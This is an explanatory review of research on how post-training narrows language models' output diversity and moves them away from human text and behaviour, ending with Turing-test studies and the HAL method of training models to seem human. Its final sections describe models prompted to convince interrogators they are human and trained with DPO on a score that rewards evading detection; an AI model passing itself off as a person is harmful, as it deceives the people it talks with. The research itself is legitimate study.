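Kirk and colleagues also raised β, which should have moved the target distribution back towards the more varied SFT model. Quality fell, as expected, but answers to the same prompt also became less varied. This doesn't follow from the formula for the target distribution, so the trained models had probably not come close to their targets.

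Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the diversity of an SFT model's outputs. Their comparison started with the SFT model, so it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed, which may have been more than RLHF removed. Measuring that loss required a comparison with the base model.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues made those measurements on 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. Three checkpoints belong to the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Six more, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

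The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, general instructions, stories and contested topics. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's SBERT diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over all tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
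|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

In both lines, SFT removed more variety than any other stage, and the two lines ended with nearly the same amount. DPO removed little in the Think line, perhaps because little was left to remove after SFT.

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of its variety, rather than from the base model. Further SFT on different data reduced the loss to 38%. SFT can therefore increase a model's variety as well as reduce it, depending on the training data.

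Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of teacher models. The Think examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from a wider mixture that included several GPT models. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning text and added new kinds of task. Retraining a model that had lost variety may also have restored some of it. A direct test would vary only the number of teachers.

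The averages also combine tasks on which the stages behaved very differently. Grouping the per-task results for the Instruct line makes this visible:

| Instruct line | Lost in SFT | Lost in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks closest to chat: general instructions, instructions with format rules, stories, contested topics, real users' requests | 55% | 8% |
| Ten other tasks: summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions | 29% | 31% |

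So the large effect of DPO comes mostly from tasks such as summarising news, where it removed 53% of the base model's variety after SFT had removed 20%. Kirk and colleagues also found that preference training narrowed summaries. For open-ended chat requests, SFT accounted for most of the loss in both lines. Other studies point to other stages. *Mind the Gap*, for instance, found the steepest drop in story writing at DPO, so the Olmo pattern may not hold for every training recipe.

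The last row of the first table doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because most of the RL-Zero models had barely improved, and a training stage that changes a model little will also preserve its variety. On school mathematics, these models answered 50–61% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

The main exception was a version that trained for longer on programming, which produced a large gain in quality. It solved 66% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Its programs as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike, with an SBERT diversity of 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model.

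Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning makes the answers similar. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so the models had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school mathematics and by 32 on HumanEval, and on most tasks the answers remained as similar as before. They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their per-task scores include clear exceptions. On three sets of summaries, the finished model's SBERT diversity roughly doubled. Its summaries also beat the references far less often, for example 50% of the time instead of 98% on one set of news articles, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

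### Better stories, more alike

The base model's outputs were most varied on the story task, where 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories. The next table shows each version's Vendi score for stories and its win rate against the base model, as judged by a GPT model.

| Model | Wins against the base model | Effective number of stories in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 |
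| Instruct after SFT | 93.1% | 3.2 |
| Instruct after DPO | 96.9% | 2.8 |
| Instruct, finished | 97.3% | 2.6 |
| Think after SFT | 96.8% | 2.9 |
| Think after DPO | 98.0% | 2.6 |
| Think, finished | 97.3% | 2.6 |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 49–55% | 6.7–7.0 |

SFT produced nearly all of the measured gain in quality and most of the loss of variety. The later stages reduced variety a little further and changed the win rate by only a few points. They may have improved the stories more than the win rate indicates, since it can hardly rise once a model wins 97% of its comparisons. Comparing each version with the previous one would reveal more than comparing them all with the base model.

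The Vendi score's fall from 6.9 to 2.6 overstates the loss to a reader, because the score also counts the base model's failed stories as variety. It is also unclear how far to trust the judge, since Karouzos and colleagues warn that language models have known weaknesses in judging creative writing. They treat the win rates as supplementary evidence.

### Removing errors and losing good answers

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of mistakes from true narrowing, the loss of correct alternatives that users could have had. As a share of the whole loss in SBERT diversity, this is

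true narrowing = fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers

By their calculation, this share is 83% on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable format rules. It is 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (basic programming problems) and under 10% on HumanEval.

Applying the formula to their average scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model gives somewhat different figures:

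| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | True narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In both sets of figures, true narrowing is greatest on IFEval and least on HumanEval, but the figures for MBPP differ a great deal. Part of the uncertainty comes from the method, which can use a prompt only if a model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model's score for correct answers therefore comes from fewer and probably easier prompts than the tuned model's.

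A second measure supports the contrast between the two programming tasks. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, such as the arrangement of loops and conditions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On MBPP, the average difference fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59.

IFEval is the closest of these tasks to ordinary chat. An answer counts as correct if it follows the request's rules, such as those on format, whatever else it says. The base model already followed the rules about 45% of the time, and those answers were nearly as varied as the rest. Removing failures could therefore explain very little of the loss of variety.

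Losing correct alternatives causes practical problems even where every question has a single right answer. A common way to improve reliability is to draw several answers and take the most frequent. On school mathematics, doing this with 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the finished Think model's by only 0.4. Much of this difference is because the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little left to gain.

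It is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Voting, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. But on questions designed to attract a popular misconception, voting was usually less accurate than a single attempt.

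### More usable answers from fewer ideas

Shypula and colleagues' results seem at first to show the opposite. They tested Llama models of several sizes with three styles of prompt, and preference-tuned models scored higher than base models on effective semantic diversity, their measure of how many different usable answers a model gives.

On open-ended programming tasks, reinforcement learning raised this score above the SFT level by about 2.5 standard deviations. Among programs that ran correctly, it lowered variety by about 3.1 standard deviations. The score still rose because the extra working programs more than made up for the repetition. DPO's advantage over SFT was small and could have been due to chance.

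For stories, the scores come from a GPT model's ratings. The table averages the scores over the three prompt styles for one model family (Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 models built on it). All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9 |
| After SFT | 57 | 59 | 19 |
| After DPO | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| After reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 19 |

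SFT doubled the usable variety. DPO then made the stories much better but also much more alike, so usable variety stayed the same. The DPO model is the better choice for a reader who wants one good story, but someone who wants ten different ones and doesn't mind discarding some might prefer the SFT model.

These figures are less favourable to preference tuning than the paper's summary, which reports a large and significant advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT on stories. That advantage is missing from the Tülu 3 scores at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Tuned models also do not always score higher than their base models. Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4 for effective semantic diversity, less than half the base model's score, because the judge rated its stories poorly.

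The findings on Olmo and Llama are compatible because they answer different questions. Karouzos and colleagues measured how different the answers were from one another. Shypula and colleagues measured how many different good answers a user gets from a fixed number of attempts, which also depends on how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose a share v of a model's answers are usable, and these are spread equally over m ideas. Each attempt then produces any particular idea with probability v/m, so the expected number of different usable ideas after n attempts is

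m × [1 − (1 − v/m)ⁿ]

Take a base model with 50 ideas and 20% usable answers, and a tuned model with 8 ideas and 90% usable answers:

| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 8.0 |

The tuned model is well ahead after 10 attempts and slightly ahead after 32, the number Shypula and colleagues used. The base model overtakes it after about 43 attempts and has produced twice as many ideas after 100. The tuned model is therefore better for asking a chatbot for a few suggestions, but the base model may be better for generating thousands of examples and filtering them automatically.

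The balance also depends on how good the base model already is. On the Olmo school mathematics problems, the base model gave about 8.5 correct answers in 16, equivalent to 1.7 distinct solutions by the Vendi score. The finished Think model gave about 15 correct answers, equivalent to 1.3 distinct solutions. The base model succeeded often enough that tuning reduced the number of different correct solutions as well as the variety across all answers.

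### Similarity between companies' models

Switching to another company's chatbot may not give a user much more variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of real users' open-ended requests, called Infinity-Chat, to measure how similar answers were within each model and between models. It found high similarity across many model families and sizes. In its best-known example, the paper describes the models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" as falling into two clusters.

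Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They analyzed the metaphors with several statistical methods and had a language model label what each one compared time to. None of these methods supported the claim of two clusters.

Their second objection is that Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline for judging similarity. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, even if two people with nothing in common wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to the shared prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

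This objection applies less to the Olmo comparisons, because every checkpoint was given the same prompts and therefore the same subject. But if a base model strays from the subject and its tuned version does not, some of the measured loss of variety comes only from the tuned version following the prompt more closely.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety, so they also reject the conclusion that only changes in training can help. The rejected conclusion resembles one that Karouzos and colleagues had drawn about Olmo, mainly because one intervention, removing the reasoning, had failed.

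Evidence that does not rely on embeddings also suggests that different companies' models are somewhat similar. For example, Hamilton and Mimno found lighthouses in stories from four current models. Comparing these with stories that people wrote for the same prompt would show how unusual the lighthouses are. The models probably resemble each other partly because developers train on output from one another's models, as Olmo 3's developers did.

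## Checking how far training moves a model from human text and behaviour

Researchers can measure lost variety by comparing a tuned model with its base model. Measuring lost human-likeness also requires a record of what people did or wrote in the same situation. Psychology experiments supply such records for behaviour. For text, researchers usually cut a human document in two, have a model continue the first part, and compare its continuation with the second.

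### Predicting people's responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Each participant's session is a plain-language transcript of the instructions, questions and responses in order. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a compound such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was an English word and another if it was not. Other experiments involve gambling, memory, economic games or moral dilemmas.

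Binz and colleagues gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person did next. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = average of −log p(the person's actual response)

A lower score is better. A response that the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the score, one at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 5% adds 3.0, so the penalty is largest when the model gives a very low probability to something a person does.

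They tested base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families against versions trained to follow instructions, to reason at length or to process images. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The table gives the average loss as an effect size, Cohen's d, and adds instruction-tuned models from four generations of Qwen.

| Tuned models | Loss against the base model (d) |
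|---|---|
| Vision | 0.07 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 |

Qwen's base models improved from one generation to the next, so the gap could widen even if newer tuned models predict people no worse than older ones did. The unfamiliar plain-text format of the transcripts does not explain the gap, because the tuned models did worse when Binz and colleagues added the markers that normally surround a chat message.

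### How large the loss is

Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average NLL of the tuned model − average NLL of the base model) / standard deviation of the NLLs

Binz and colleagues calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and most of these losses are smaller. But the standard deviation is large for any model, because some human responses are much easier to predict than others, and a large standard deviation lowers d.

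An earlier paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), reports an improvement in NLL from 0.58 to 0.44, a d of 0.20. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to a person's actual choice rose from 56% to 64%. If NLL had the same spread in Psych-201, a loss of 0.11 in d would lower that probability from 56% to about 52%, and a loss of 0.16 to about 50%.

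A difference of four percentage points hardly matters for guessing a single choice, so either model would work. It matters more for simulating whole sessions, because the difference compounds. Over a session of 100 choices, the base model would give the person's whole sequence a probability about 2,000 times higher than the tuned model would.

### Overconfidence or a different ranking

Tuned models might rank the options as people do but be too sure of the favourite. Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring accuracy, the share of responses that match the model's top-ranked option. Suppose again that 60 of 100 people take £40 for certain over a coin toss for £100:

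| Model's probability for the certain money | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, like the group | 60% | 0.67 |
| 95%, same favourite but overconfident | 60% | 1.23 |
| 40%, different favourite | 40% | 0.75 |

Overconfidence alone raises the NLL without changing accuracy. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, however, the tuned models were also less accurate than their base models, so training had changed how they ranked some of the options. Greater determinism therefore cannot be the only cause of the higher NLL, though it could account for much of it. To measure how much of the increase remains without overconfidence, one could set each tuned model's temperature to the value that best fits the human responses.

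The loss appeared in every area of psychology Binz and colleagues examined, and was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They suggest that a base model is well suited to language tasks because it is a model of human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites the rules of thumb people use. They did not test either explanation.

### Describing the participant

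Researchers who simulate people often begin the prompt with a description of the person, a technique called persona induction. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving whatever they knew of the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers. Adding the interview changed prediction by between −0.02 and +0.02 in d. The effect was also small in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

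This result covers only predictions of individuals, and a description might still make a simulated group more realistic. The transcripts also include the participant's earlier responses, so by the fiftieth choice the model has 49 examples of the person's behaviour, which may be more informative than an age and a nationality. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much a description would help before the person has made any choices.

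### Centaur: training on human choices

Post-training for assistants moves models away from human behaviour, but other training can move them closer. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on the choices of about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. They used a form of SFT in which the example answers were people's actual responses, including mistakes. Training changed only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

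Binz and colleagues (2025) report that Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, it improved on its base model by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Even with that uncertainty, the gain is probably at least as large as the average loss from instruction tuning.

Predicting behaviour in new experiments is harder than predicting new people in familiar ones. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. All 14 predicted new participants in the training experiments better than the study's best untuned model, which had 14 billion parameters. Only three beat it on 18 experiments that were new to them. This suggests that training on familiar experiments is a poor substitute for size when the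 experiment is new. It does not mean that training made the models worse than their own base versions, because many of them were much smaller than the untuned model.

A low NLL also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour when a model makes all the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a game with two options, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds the odds switched. A rule that repeats the previous choice predicts most of a player's moves, since players rarely switch, but a simulated player that follows it may never adapt to the change. Centaur predicted the game well when given another player's moves. When it played alone, in some runs it kept choosing the worse option to the end.

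The reference player in that game was a simple learning model, so this was not a direct comparison with people. A second game did use human data. The 2025 paper reports that Centaur earned about as much as people in that game and explored to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues looked at how its choices changed over the rounds and found that, unlike people, it did not tend to explore more when many rounds were left. Both findings can be correct, because a simulation can match people's total score while making different choices along the way.

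### Where tuned models predict people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that base models' advantage in predicting people's choices depends on the situation. They compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on games such as multi-round bargaining and on one-time choices. They judged the better model in each comparison to be the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did.

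| Situation | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The reversal also occurred within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuned models predict the behaviour people approve of or textbooks recommend, which works for a first move, before anyone has a reason to retaliate or a reputation to protect. In the one-off games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, and so were people's choices.

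Differences in method may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the loss that Binz and colleagues found in every area. The two teams scored the models differently. NLL penalises a model whose probabilities are all too extreme by the same factor, but correlation does not. Psych-201 transcripts also include the participant's earlier responses, so most of the dataset's predictions resemble those for the later rounds of a game more than the first.

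### Overlap with human text

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared how people, base models and tuned models continued the openings of 500 human documents. They kept only model continuations within 20% of the length of the human one. They searched for word sequences from the continuations in a large collection of text, nearly all from before 2023, when little text on the web came from chat models.

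Their measure, overlap density, is

ρ(t) = (1/N) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)

where N is the number of words in the text t, and ℓᵢ is the length of the longest sequence starting at word i that also occurs in the collection. For example, take the six words "the lighthouse keeper hummed at gulls". Suppose the collection contains "the lighthouse keeper", "hummed at" and "at gulls", but no longer match. The lengths are then 3, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which gives a density of 11/6, or about 1.8.

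| Type of text | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In all five types of text, the tuned models' output overlapped least with the collection. But the drop from human to base text was larger than the drop from base to tuned text, so most of the gap between human and tuned text existed before post-training. The human scores may be inflated, because the collection includes some of the human documents' sources. The comparison between base and tuned models avoids that problem. Overlap is also an imperfect sign of human-likeness, because clichés raise it and original phrasing lowers it.

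The base and tuned models also received different prompts. The base model continued the raw opening, while the tuned model received a description of the topic and an instruction to write, for example, a news article beginning with given words. Anand and colleagues used different formats because each kind of model performs badly with the other's, but some of the difference in style may come from the instruction.

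*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that two small base models described abstract concepts in a more human-like way than their tuned versions did. The base models needed worked examples to do the task at all. When the examples favoured one kind of description, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points and the tuned models' by 3 to 4. Examples that happen to resemble human answers could therefore make a base model look more human-like than it is.

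### What AI detectors recognise

Anand and colleagues also ran the continuations through detectors of AI-written text. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Models wrote both sets of texts, so the detectors must be responding to something that post-training adds or strengthens.

The detectors' results do not show that 91% of the base models' texts were indistinguishable from human writing. Anand and colleagues ranked the detectors by how well they separated tuned models' text from people's. Commercial detectors are presumably trained mainly on chat models' output, so they may miss base text. Overlap density, which does not rely on such training, did separate base text from human text. Anand and colleagues had also used a language model to screen out broken base outputs, some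 of which a reader would easily have recognised as machine-written.

Pangram's accuracy was close to 100% on four types of text but only 60% on scientific abstracts, where guessing would give 50%. A high detection rate also does not mean that readers would notice anything, since a model that software detects easily can still pass for a person in conversation.

### Style across types of text

Detectors do not show how the style has changed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes style with six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One runs from involved writing, like a chat between friends, to informational writing, like an encyclopedia entry. Another separates text that depends on a shared situation ("she left it there yesterday") from text whose references are clear without that context.

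The benchmark gives a model the first 500 words of a human text and compares its continuation with the real one. The score on dimension d is

b_d = average difference between the human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between the two human halves

The denominator accounts for how much people's own style changes within a text. The overall distance from human style is the square root of the sum of the six squared scores. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B differed from the real continuations only about as much as the second halves of human texts differed from the first. Most models shifted towards more informational and explicit writing. Changing the temperature made no systematic difference, so a developer can't expect to correct the style by raising it.

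The shifts were much larger in Czech than in English. Even the closest model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall distance of almost 40, which the worst models in English barely exceeded. No true base model in the study wrote usable Czech, so it is unknown how much post-training contributed to these shifts.

Because the score averages the differences, texts that are too informal can cancel out texts that are too formal. A model that wrote everything in the same middling style could score well despite its lack of diversity. The benchmark therefore also plots individual texts, and these plots show that the tuned version of Llama 3.1 gave some very different texts almost the same style.

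Base models look less human-like when judged by how many of their features are unusual. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text on 24 features and found that every model, including the base models, differed by more than 10% on at least 15 of them. This count treats an 11% difference the same as a 1,000% difference, so it can miss large changes in degree. For instance, one small tuned Olmo model used headings about 2,000 times as often as people did.

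### Grammar in dialogue

People tend to reuse each other's grammar when they talk. After hearing "I gave you the book", a speaker becomes more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" rather than "you sent the letter to your mother". *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) measured this reuse in 707 English dialogues where models had replaced one speaker. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". The basic measure was how often a rule from the previous turn appeared in the reply.

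Eight base models reused 14–17% of the rules, and their tuned versions reused 19–26%. But tuned models also wrote replies with more grammatical structure, which gives more chances for a match. They even overlapped more with unrelated turns from other dialogues. Holding the amount of structure constant reversed the comparison:

| Measure | Base models against the person replaced | Tuned models against the person replaced |
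|---|---|---|
| Total overlap with the previous turn | Slightly more in four, no clear difference in four | More in all eight |
| Overlap with the amount of structure held constant | More in all eight, with odds 2.0 to 2.5 times as high | Somewhat more in five, no clear difference in three |

Base models were closer to people in total overlap, but tuned models were closer in their tendency to reuse a rule when given the same opportunity. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), whose dialogues Eberstadt used, had similarly found that base models often adapted other features of their style too much to the other speaker, while tuned models were often closer to people.

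The dialogues came from websites for learners of English and may not resemble ordinary conversation. The models could write at most 40 tokens per turn, a limit the human speakers did not have. Some of the overlap between a reply and the turn before it may come from their shared topic rather than from adopting the grammar. The comparison also holds constant the amount of structure in a reply, which the model itself determines, so it describes a difference without showing what caused it.

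### When the difference is wanted

Developers intended some of the distance from people. If most participants get a logic puzzle wrong, a model that solves it assigns a low probability to their answers and gets a worse NLL, but an assistant should still solve the puzzle. Spelling everything out also helps in a manual, because readers cannot ask what "it" or "there" refers to. Even in casual chat, raters did not clearly prefer a more human-like tone.

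The same distance from human behaviour is a fault when a model is meant to simulate people. Binz and colleagues hope that models could play patients for trainee psychiatrists, predict how the public will respond to a policy, or help plan lessons around the mistakes students make. A simulated student who never makes the usual mistakes would not help a teacher plan those lessons.

Current tuned models do not easily switch between giving correct answers when asked for help and human ones when asked to predict people, though one model could in principle do both. When Shapira and colleagues told models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, base models did better than tuned models in 105 of 108 comparisons. Asking a model to act selfish or emotional did not close the gap either.

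Researchers who simulate repeated interactions therefore have good reason to use a base model or one trained on human choices. But base models are harder to use. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with the start of a structured record, so the next token had to be a decision. With some looser endings, the total probability base models gave to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. For one-off choices, a tuned model is easier to prompt and, on their evidence, usually more accurate.

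In creative writing, chat models often exaggerate. The stylistic benchmark compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that only continues text, though OpenAI had used human feedback on both. The two versions wrote news and academic text in almost the same way, but the chat version's humour, mystery and romance were further towards the extremes of their genres. GPT-4.5 also exaggerated when it continued a memoir about hope. It called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving", while the human author explained plainly why hope is more than a wish.

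## Training a model to seem human

Ordinary post-training makes a model less like people as a side effect. Some researchers now train models directly to be human-like, which usually means being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. The Turing test is the standard measure of this, and one group has turned Turing test transcripts into training data.

### GPT-4.5 in the Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange text messages with two witnesses at once, another participant and a program. Both tried to pass for the human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to pick the human. The 284 participants were psychology students and people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

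In a minimal prompt, Jones and Bergen told some models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen the longer prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

| Witness | Share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human |
|---|---|
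| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without further training. The model could already write convincingly like a stranger, but did not do so when told only to seem human.

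A perfect imitation would be judged human in half its games. GPT-4.5 was judged human in 73%, so anyone who reversed the interrogators' verdicts would have found the human in 73% of games. GPT-4.5 was therefore still distinguishable from people by the standard of Hashimoto and colleagues' ideal guesser. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They add that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a model can seem more human than most of them, and that people told to play a slangy 19-year-old might have won as often as GPT-4.5.

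That idea of a human has little to do with quality. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they most often justified their verdicts by a witness's style of language. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, so a model that answers too well is easier to identify as a machine. Lack of variety did not hurt GPT-4.5, which could play the same young person in every game because no interrogator met it with its persona more than once.

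### Later tests

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the same persona, while Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over chance was only marginally significant. In Finland, the judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) were right about 17 conversations, wrong about 16 and undecided about three. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate ability to spot the model.

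Other formats have been harder for models. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people distinguished AI from human participants with 72% accuracy, perhaps because the AI messages were more than three times as long. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) picked the real group discussion over a generated one 61% of the time. Models do even worse in speech, where the best English system in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human in 38% of cases, compared with 87% for human speakers. These studies used different models and prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of format, but they show that success in a short text chat does not carry over to every setting.

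Interrogators also sometimes mistake real people for machines. In an earlier test with a single witness, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4.

### HAL: turning transcripts into a reward

Jones and Bergen found their persona by trial and error. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque used the same transcripts to try to identify what makes a witness seem human. They excluded games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words. In the remaining 557 games, interrogators had identified the human 55% of the time.

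GPT-5 read both conversations from each game, guessed which witness was human and gave three to five reasons. It was right 65% of the time. Many of its 2,735 reasons meant the same thing, so the researchers grouped them into 53 clusters by meaning and had a language model condense those into 32 traits, such as using lowercase or building on the other person's message.

GPT-5 then rated every conversation separately, from 1 to 5 on each trait. A logistic regression found the weights that best separated human witnesses from AI ones, and classified 77% of conversations correctly. Keeping only the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative, lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The result is the HL16Q score:

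HL16Q = W₁A₁ + W₂A₂ + … + W₁₆A₁₆ − 2.66

Here Aᵢ is the rating on trait i and Wᵢ is its weight. Hasan and colleagues checked the score on 146 conversations from a separate study of communication about cancer. Conversations with human patients averaged −1.7, and those with AI patients averaged −4.7. A random conversation with a human patient outscored a random one with an AI patient about 91% of the time, though the AI was GPT-3.5, an old model.

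To create training data, the researchers invented 1,800 patients, each with a biography, an illness and a reason to see a doctor. Eight language models wrote dialogues for these patients, and GPT-5 scored them. If the scores of two dialogues for the same patient differed by at least half a standard deviation, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. This produced 7,175 pairs, which the researchers used to train seven models with DPO. Language models wrote both dialogues in each pair, so the training favoured the more human-seeming of two machine texts.

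Finally, 69 participants played doctors and chatted with two AI patients side by side. They made 326 usable comparisons of which patient seemed more human:

| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B after HAL | 227 | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B before HAL | 207 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% |

A "certain" verdict counted as a full win, a "likely" one as three quarters of a win and a tie as half. Each win rate combines results against both opponents. The counts imply that only 108 comparisons matched the trained Qwen model against the version before HAL training. The totals would be the same if those 108 had all been ties and the trained version had scored 72% against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 58% for the earlier version. The researchers' Elo ratings, calculated from the same data, imply that the trained version would win about 55% of direct comparisons, which is hard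 to distinguish from a tie with so few comparisons. The evidence that HAL training helped is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

### What the trait score rewards

Nine of the 16 traits have negative weights, although GPT-5 had proposed all of them as signs of a human. Some of the largest weights in each direction are:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | +0.71 |
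| Lowercase texting style | +0.47 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |
| Niche cultural references from personal memory | −0.50 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |

Hasan and colleagues explain that the weights reflect whatever separated people from AI in this dataset. Many of its AI witnesses were instructed to use slang and show an interest in internet culture, which may be why slang and cultural references count as signs of a machine. The traits also overlap, and a regression weight measures only what a trait adds once the others are known. Still, DPO trains on the total score, which favours a curt, careless partner who asks no questions.

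The score can also exceed the human average. A conversation rated 5 on every positive trait and 1 on every negative one would score about 12, whereas human patients averaged −1.7. A model could in principle keep raising its score while becoming less like a person.

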